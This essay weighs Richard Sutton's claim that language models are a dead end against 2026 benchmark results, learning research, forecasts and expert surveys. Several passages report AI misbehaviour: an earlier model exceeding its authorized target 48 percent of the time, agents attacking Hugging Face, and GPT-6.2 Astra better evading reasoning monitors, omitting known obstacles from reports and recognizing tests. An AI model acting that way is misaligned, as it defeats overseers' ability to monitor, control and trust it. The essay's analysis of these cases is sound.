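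OpenAI also gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were allowed to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, but Astra never did. A system that tries a forbidden way around an obstacle is pursuing an outcome in any ordinary sense, and so were the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

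An RL agent doesn't choose its reward, so these goals can still count as goals even though Sutton could object that they come from the user or the company. He told Patel that the reward function in reinforcement learning is "arbitrary" and could be about winning at chess or getting nuts. He thinks part of the reward should come from understanding the environment better. That might well make an agent a better learner, but an agent without that reward still has goals.

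### Unfamiliar games

ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 comes close to directly checking the claim about unexpected events. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. Players must try things to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win, with little reward along the way. People can solve all of the games.

In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent. In September Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that runs a model and determines what it sees at each step. It is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9 percent when ARC Prize ran it with OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and compresses long histories.

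Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 7.8 percent with 62.7 percent, still an eightfold improvement.

Astra also needed less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions even after AI learned to solve the games.

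In one maze game with guards, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. Sutton had told Patel that language models don't predict what will happen in any meaningful sense and don't change when they are wrong. That claim is hard to reconcile with a system that checks its own predictions.

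In August 2026, Khurram Javed said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that today's systems totally lack the ability to come up with new abstractions, learn models of the world with them, and plan. Weeks later, ARC Prize reported that Astra had invented a compact notation as it played the games, recording where objects were, how they interacted, and which moves to make in what order. That looks like a small version of what Javed said was missing.

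It is a very small version, though. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. In his Shanghai talk, Sutton said a model of the world should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" A language model can give a sensible answer based on what people have written about their jobs. But it usually gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, and its weights won't change if it was wrong.

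### Does a change of context count as learning?

Astra's weights did not change during the games. All it learned about each game was in its context, the text and stored reasoning that it takes as input at each step. Sutton's statement that a language model will not change after a surprise is therefore correct if he means its weights, but the games contradict it if he means its behaviour.

An example shows why people can disagree about the word "learning". Suppose a gambler faces two slot machines, one of which pays out 30 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. He follows the rule "play each machine ten times, then stick with the one that paid more". The rule never changes, but his choice of machine depends on his results, and he usually ends up at the better one. Patel would say that he has learned something. Sutton could reply that the rule allows for only one kind of discovery, because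 after he had settled on the better machine, he would not find out if the other began to pay out 90 percent of the time a month later.

Every learning system, including Sutton's own, has a part that stays fixed. In temporal-difference learning, the value estimates change after each step, but the formula that updates them doesn't. When a language model is in use, its weights act as the formula and its context as the estimates. RL training on many tasks can also make the weights better at using context, much as someone could find a better update formula.

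This seems to me a good reply to the claim that a model with fixed weights learns nothing, but it doesn't show that context is enough. Javed says that a model has already learned, during training, how to respond to different contexts. He contrasts this with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet, so the brain can revise even something that had been true for 20 years.

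Better use of context can still improve a model's performance greatly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results of letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and compress its history. Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. With OpenAI's context management, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than its best score on the standard harness. How well the system retained its experience mattered more than how hard it reasoned at each turn. Sutton can take this as support for his emphasis on experience, and Patel as support for his view that context can store it.

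The limits of context show up over longer periods. A large context window holds perhaps a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. An employee who read and heard 30,000 words a day would fill it in 25 working days. Compression makes room, but it may throw out a detail that matters months later. And unless someone saves the notes, Astra starts each game with nothing it learned from earlier ones.

The human brain uses both kinds of storage. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually, rather like an artificial network adjusting its weights. A context window is a bit like the hippocampus, but today's models don't transfer anything from it into their weights.

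Some company researchers expected to close this gap quickly. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In August 2026, Javed still called continual learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

Cursor's models, which do update their weights from use, are a partial exception. The company reported in September 2025 that it kept retraining Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. This is learning from experience with real consequences, and it started from a language model, as Patel said it could. But Javed wants a model that one person could teach, and Tab isn't that yet.

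### Proofs, recall and discovery

Sutton defines generalization as the effect, good or bad, that training in one situation has on behaviour in others. He told Patel that ordinary training finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in it favours a solution that carries over well to new ones. When models do generalize well, he thinks it's because researchers kept fiddling until they did. That explanation is hard to test because it can account for any success. It also matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the finished system can handle new problems.

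He made a better point about evidence, which is that nobody knows everything a language model has read. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the public list of these problems, replied that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. But three months later, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, produced a solution to Erdős problem 728 that mathematicians couldn't find in earlier work.

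The results since then are harder to explain as recall. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that every network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch released that tier in July 2025, but Epoch has since corrected the problems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

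Sutton wouldn't count any of this as learning about the world, since he treats proof as planning with known rules. A system can't learn from a theorem how a customer will react to a price rise.

But chess and Go also have known rules, and Sutton said in the Sequoia interview that AlphaZero's success made him feel vindicated. If AlphaZero is evidence for learning from experience, a language model that improves by attempting proofs and seeing which ones work should be some evidence for it too. Unlike AlphaZero, the language model began with human text, which by Sutton's account should have held it back.

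According to The Decoder, Sutton also claimed in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries. That could be true of a model working alone. But a model connected to Lean, the program that checked AlphaProof's work, can have its proofs checked, keep those that pass and discard the rest. Sutton's objection is much stronger in fields that have no such checker.

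The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a claim that someone used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians have to confirm that the statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Until they do, the claim is no evidence either way.

### Expert work with fixed weights

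In the Sequoia interview, Sutton ridiculed the idea of getting "PhD-level" expertise out of something that no longer learns. That idea now looks reasonable in computer security. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which skilled people had been examining for two decades. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor it released late in 2026, also reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, which means roughly that the model is as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career research engineer would be.

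METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

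That is fast progress, but METR's tasks leave out much of what Sutton is talking about. Most are software tasks whose results a computer can score. METR compares models with a skilled person who is new to the project, not with someone who has worked on it for years. So a model can do very well on these tasks without showing that it would get better at a job over time.

Research is a harder test because nobody can score it automatically. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and newer models might do better. Still, Sutton would expect agents to be better at engineering than at research, since an agent finds out at once when a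 program crashes, while a sense of which results are worth having usually comes from years in a field.

Some evidence from robots is closer to Sutton's example of squirrels. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts a day would get about 40 wrong. Production lines are also much more predictable than a squirrel's surroundings.

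Sutton's fourth claim therefore fails for well-defined tasks that take a person a day or two. For jobs in which people improve over months, the little evidence available favours him.

### Who gets the credit?

Progress on the usual tests hasn't slowed, as it should have if human data had already set a ceiling. PYMNTS reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The best score in early September 2026 had been 53.

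But these models no longer learn only from human text. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A supporter of language models can reasonably say that they kept improving and did things Sutton thought they couldn't, and Sutton can reasonably say that the same models improved because their makers had to add learning from experience.

To separate them, someone would have to compare three systems built with similar resources: one trained only on text, one trained on text and then by RL, and one trained by RL from scratch. Developers have in effect compared the first two, and RL helped enormously with mathematics and code. No one has built the third for general tasks, though Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is reportedly trying.

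So far the evidence supports Sutton and Silver's view that practice can take AI beyond what imitation alone achieves. It counts against Sutton's claim that starting with human knowledge always ends badly, because the most capable general systems all started that way. He might still be right in the long run. Javed argues that a new approach will almost certainly perform worse before it performs better, and that the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. This would explain why no rival to language models has appeared, but none would have appeared if the alternatives simply didn't work, either.

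When Patel asked Sutton whether the bitter lesson would still hold once AI did the research, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that needn't apply to the next 70 years. If he is right, we can't predict what will happen to language models from the history of chess and speech recognition.

### Harm within a single task

Even if language models are a dead end, today's models could still be dangerous, because a system can do harm with what it already knows and what it learns as it works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned a good deal from one another without any change to their weights.

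The most serious harm within a task would come from a capable model that hid what it was doing. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra could often recognize tests too, so its perfect score on staying within its authorized target is less reassuring than it sounds.

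Learning in context can also be hard to inspect. Under OpenAI's context management, ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that Astra carried from one turn to the next, and the notes it could see were in a dense shorthand that Astra had made up. Silver and Sutton warned that agents that learn from experience might become harder to interpret, and a language model with fixed weights already has some of this problem.

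Continual learning would add other dangers. A company can test a model with fixed weights and then release exact copies of it. If the weights kept changing in use, each copy would drift from the tested version and might develop habits that no other copy had. Fixed weights also help defenders, because a model that fails to break into a bank today will be no better at it next month unless someone has saved its notes or retrained it.

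## Do attitudes to succession color forecasts about language models?

The evidence on language models is mixed enough that people's hopes and fears could influence how they read it. Sutton welcomes succession by AI and also expects something better to replace language models, so a critic might suspect that one view supports the other. But the two views are logically independent, because whether AIs should take over from people is mostly a question about values, and whether a network trained on text can become generally intelligent is a question about how learning works.

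### All four combinations

Steven Byrnes shares much of Sutton's technical view and is alarmed by it. He expects powerful AI to be more like the game-playing program MuZero than like language models. He also thinks Silver and Sutton's "sloppy thinking puts billions of lives at risk", though he considers Sutton "mistaken rather than omnicidal". Stuart Russell also doubts that scaling is enough and opposes succession.

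Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, fears AI and expects a lot from language models. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which descendants of these models automate AI research and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. Patel is harder to place because he thinks language models are a good foundation and accepts that succession will happen, but wants to steer it.

The hardest combination to find is a named person who both welcomes succession and trusts language models. The closest example is an unnamed company researcher whom Sigal Samuel described in Vox, who could accept human extinction because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit. That argument depends on the successors being something like language models. So a wish for succession could make someone more optimistic about language models, and Sutton's wish for it doesn't obviously explain his doubts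 about them.

Wishful thinking would also tend to push him toward the opposite forecast, because someone who looked forward to superintelligence would be pleased to hear that today's most successful method was about to produce it.

### Sutton doesn't expect a long wait

People sometimes hear "language models are a dead end" as "advanced AI is far away". Sutton's own forecasts don't support that reading.

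| When he gave it | What he was forecasting | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2015 | Human-level AI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never |
| March 2025 | Human-like intelligence | One in four by 2030, even odds by 2040 |
| June 2025 | Superintelligent agents | Several decades |
| July 2026 | AGI | Another 5, 10 or even 20 years |

The first row comes from Sutton's old slides and the second from BetaKit. Sutton gave IBM the same odds in 2025, and IBM's writer called them very optimistic compared with those of his peers. "Several decades" comes from NUS's paraphrase of his lecture in Singapore and refers to something more advanced than human-level AI, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the other estimates.

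His odds stayed the same for ten years, which means he became more optimistic about the near future, whether or not he noticed. Suppose he had originally spread the 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 evenly over the years from 2015. By 2025, ten of those fifteen years had passed without it, which removes about 16.7 points. The chance by 2030 should then have fallen to 8.3 out of the remaining 83.3, or 10 percent, and the chance by 2040 to 40 percent. He kept them at 25 and 50, either because he took account of encouraging progress or because he repeated his old numbers without recalculating. The slides call the estimate an educated guess, so the second explanation is quite possible.

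Either way, he thought in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of human-level AI within five years, and he expected it to come from a method other than language models. If Byrnes is right about how such agents would treat people, the forecast is not reassuring.

### Rooting for a method

Sutton's bitter lesson is partly about how researchers fool themselves. On the Sequoia Capital podcast he said that people with "an affection for existing human knowledge ended up wanting that to win", so they played down learning.

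The theory could apply to him too. He told Patel that, in AI's old debate over general methods versus human knowledge, he was "always hoping or rooting for the simple basic principles". He anticipated the criticism in the Sequoia interview, saying that he must seem like someone who loves learning and wants to dismiss prior knowledge, but that he is really interested in the mind, which needs both. He is probably sincere about this, as the researchers he criticizes presumably were about their own reasons.

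He finds minds that pursue their own goals the most interesting, and this could lead him to underrate imitation. He describes language models as "mimicking people", admires squirrels, and thinks it hubristic to dwell on what makes humans different from other animals. Someone with these views will naturally see a system that began by copying text as second-rate, perhaps before looking closely at what it can do.

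But a shared premise could produce the same pattern without any bias. Sutton thinks a mind is something with goals that learns by pursuing them. On that definition, a pure text predictor isn't much of a mind, and an AI that does qualify is a being it would be wrong to enslave. His doubts about language models and his dislike of controlling AI would then both follow from what he thinks a mind is. If he is wrong about that, both views lose support, but he would have made an honest mistake.

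### Calm, politics and regulation

Sutton told Patel that much of people's reaction to succession "has to do with just how you feel about change". His low opinion of the present makes him open to change, but it also gives him less reason to look for ways it could go wrong.

A person who is calm about AI eventually succeeding humans may therefore put less effort into warnings about the next few years. Byrnes accuses Silver and Sutton of a similar lack of effort. He says that researchers already knew the flaws in the pair's safety proposal in 2011, that the two could easily have noticed them, and that this strongly suggests "they're not actually trying". But Silver signed the statement on extinction, so calm can't fully explain a proposal he wrote with Sutton. They may have known little about the safety literature, or wanted to keep a chapter about capabilities short.

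Someone who considers language models a passing phase may also dismiss their faults too quickly. When BetaKit asked Sutton about the dangers of AI in March 2025, he agreed that people should worry about others believing chatbots' false claims, but said this was "a problem with people being gullible", not with the technology.

Sutton's politics could matter more than his feelings about succession. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) reports that he called his views libertarian at a meeting of prize-winners in Heidelberg that September. He opposed a proposed United Nations framework for general AI, said it was "far too early for regulation about AI", and asked who would be in control, suggesting it might be Donald Trump. He would rather live in something like a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates completely.

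He told BTA that most current systems are only computational, not truly intelligent, and that he didn't know how anyone could regulate a truly intelligent one. If regulation is premature now and may be unworkable later, it is hard to see when he would accept it. "Far too early" also fits badly with his own estimate of a one-in-four chance that human-level AI would arrive within about four years of that conversation. His doubts about current AI therefore support a political position that he seems to hold for other reasons.

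### Careers and companies

Money can't explain how Sutton came to his technical views. He told Sequoia Capital that he took his post in Alberta in 2003, during a slump in AI, when he had cancer and had expected to die. Asked why he had kept doing research with perhaps months to live, he recalled a saying that people do most things out of habit or vanity, and guessed that his reason was habit. Habit can bias people too, since someone who has spent forty years on one approach has a lot to lose by giving it up.

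His company may make that harder still. Javed said Oak Lab would grow slowly because everyone it hires "has to come to see what we see", and Sutton said they wanted to be "super aligned". That is a sensible way to run a small laboratory with an unusual plan, but it leaves few people there who would tell the founders if a language model did what they were trying to do.

Silver has much more money at stake. Kahn describes Ineffable Intelligence as a bet on the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. If next year's language models did everything that Silver expects of his superlearner, the company would lose much of its value. But he and Sutton published their case for learning from experience in April 2025, nine months before he became a director of the company, so the company didn't create his belief, though it could give him a financial reason to keep it.

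The companies that sell language models have a similar but larger interest on the other side. Their customers and investors pay in the expectation that these models will keep improving, so their employees have good reason to see each weakness as something the next version will fix. Talk of AGI also helps them raise money. They do have the advantage of being able to add new kinds of learning to their products without admitting that they were wrong. Investors are now funding other approaches too. Yann LeCun, who has long criticized language models, has raised more than a billion dollars for a laboratory that pursues other methods, according to The Tech.

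People who fear AI have interests too. A safety researcher's work seems more urgent, and is easier to fund, if disaster is expected in five years rather than fifty. Byrnes works full-time on making reinforcement-learning agents safe, which he calls a lonely pursuit because, by his estimate, more than 90 percent of researchers in the field focus on language models. He agrees with Sutton about where AI is heading, and his work becomes much more important if they are right. But there is no more reason to attribute his agreement to self-interest than to attribute Sutton's optimism to it.

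### What surveys of experts found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to measuring whether such beliefs go together. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool, and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the warnings were overstated. Others saw it as an agent that would come to want control and preserve itself. Sutton shares views with both groups. Like the second, more worried group, he expects AIs with goals of their own that people can't fully control, but he is as calm as the first group.

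The safety researchers were the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. They averaged 3.57 on that statement, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. So concern about AI went along with confidence in current methods, the opposite of Sutton's position. But it appears that only seven safety researchers answered these questions, since every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths (3.57 is 25/7, for example). Most of the safety researchers had also come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

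Even if the difference is real, the survey doesn't show what caused it. People may worry because they think current methods will work, or they may take jobs in safety because they already worry, and then work with colleagues who expect AGI soon. The survey also doesn't show whether people who expected AGI earlier worried more, because Field asked when they wanted it built, not when they expected it.

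Field found that people who knew less about safety concepts were less worried. Of those surveyed, 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the claim that agents with different goals will share instrumental goals. But familiarity with the term had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. That link is too weak to explain why any one person is or isn't worried, and people may have been worried before they read about safety.

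Many people also held combinations of views that the two clusters don't predict. In the first round of answers, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent agreed with both.

Field didn't ask about succession. The closest statement in his survey was that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Across the whole sample, agreement with it had little connection with people's other beliefs, but the safety researchers, who were the most worried, agreed with it most. That is slight evidence against the idea that sympathy for AIs makes people relaxed about the danger.

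Doubts about language models are common enough that Sutton's views on succession aren't needed to explain his. *Radical Reads*, a newsletter from the investment firm Radical Ventures, summarizes a *Nature* article on a survey of 475 AI researchers. More than 75 percent thought that scaling up existing systems wouldn't lead to human-level reasoning, and 84 percent doubted that neural networks alone could match human intelligence. Very few of those researchers have publicly welcomed succession. The 84 percent may also doubt Silver's and Sutton's plans, since both plans rely heavily on neural networks.

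### When careful people still disagree

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5 percent. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, seven years after the date by which Sutton gave even odds of human-level AI.

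The date depended heavily on the wording. When the group asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. If rewording a question can move the answer by 69 years, a small effect of someone's values on their forecast would be very hard to detect.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent weeks working together on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group gave a median chance of 20 percent, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

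The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap. Yet when the institute asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or very low well-being, the sceptics said 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about what would happen this century, and the sceptics as a group did not consider AI harmless.

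This is discouraging for anyone who hopes more discussion will settle such questions, but it doesn't prove that either side was biased. The two groups may have started with very different assumptions about how often the world changes drastically, so the same evidence would change their forecasts by different amounts. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed, so their views can't show how strongly such opinions are correlated among experts in general.

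Experiments can show bias more directly, because the experimenter decides who has an interest in which answer. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had students play the two sides in a lawsuit over a traffic accident and predict what a real judge would award. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 on average when students learned their side before reading the case, and by about $6,900 when they learned it afterward. Negotiations failed 28 percent of the time when students knew their side before reading, and 6 percent of the time when they didn't.

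Nearly everyone in the AI debate had taken a side before reading the latest results. The experiment makes it likely that this affects some of them, but it can't show whom or how much. Students assigned a role for an hour also differ from scientists who chose their side after decades of work, perhaps because the evidence persuaded them.

### Predictions with dates

A forecaster's interests don't prove a forecast wrong, but a series of dated predictions could show whether the forecaster's errors tend to suit those interests. Suppose one researcher sees a 30 percent chance that the most capable general AI at the end of 2030 will have started from human text, and another sees a 90 percent chance. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. If the answer is yes, the first researcher scores 0.49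 and the second 0.01. If it's no, they score 0.09 and 0.81.

One bad forecast could be bad luck. If someone made ten independent mistakes, each equally likely to favour or disfavour their own method or company, the chance that all ten would favour it is 1 in 1,024. Predictions about AI are rarely independent, since one breakthrough can upset many of them at once, so it would take more than ten mistakes to be confident that the forecaster is biased.

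Sutton's known forecasting mistakes don't consistently favour the methods he prefers. His forecast for Go was nine years too late, although AlphaGo relied on the kind of learning he favours. He also told Patel that he hadn't expected neural networks to be so good at language. He underestimated what computers would do both times, but only the second mistake suited his preferences, and two cases are too few to show much.

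Forecasters also have an easy way to reduce bias before any results come in. When Babcock and Loewenstein's team asked students in a later experiment to list the weaknesses in their own side's case, failed negotiations fell from 35 to 4 percent. Sutton and Silver could publish the strongest evidence that language models might be enough, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the strongest evidence that they aren't.

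A deadline would matter most for Sutton, who told Patel that he is content to be out of step with his field for a long time, "perhaps decades", because he has occasionally been proved right before. Such patience served reinforcement learning well when few people believed in it, but a forecaster willing to wait decades can treat every success of language models as temporary. Other people therefore need to know what he would expect to see by 2030 if he were wrong. In August 2026 he said that he hoped to have a far better form of continual learning within a couple of years, which gives them something to check.
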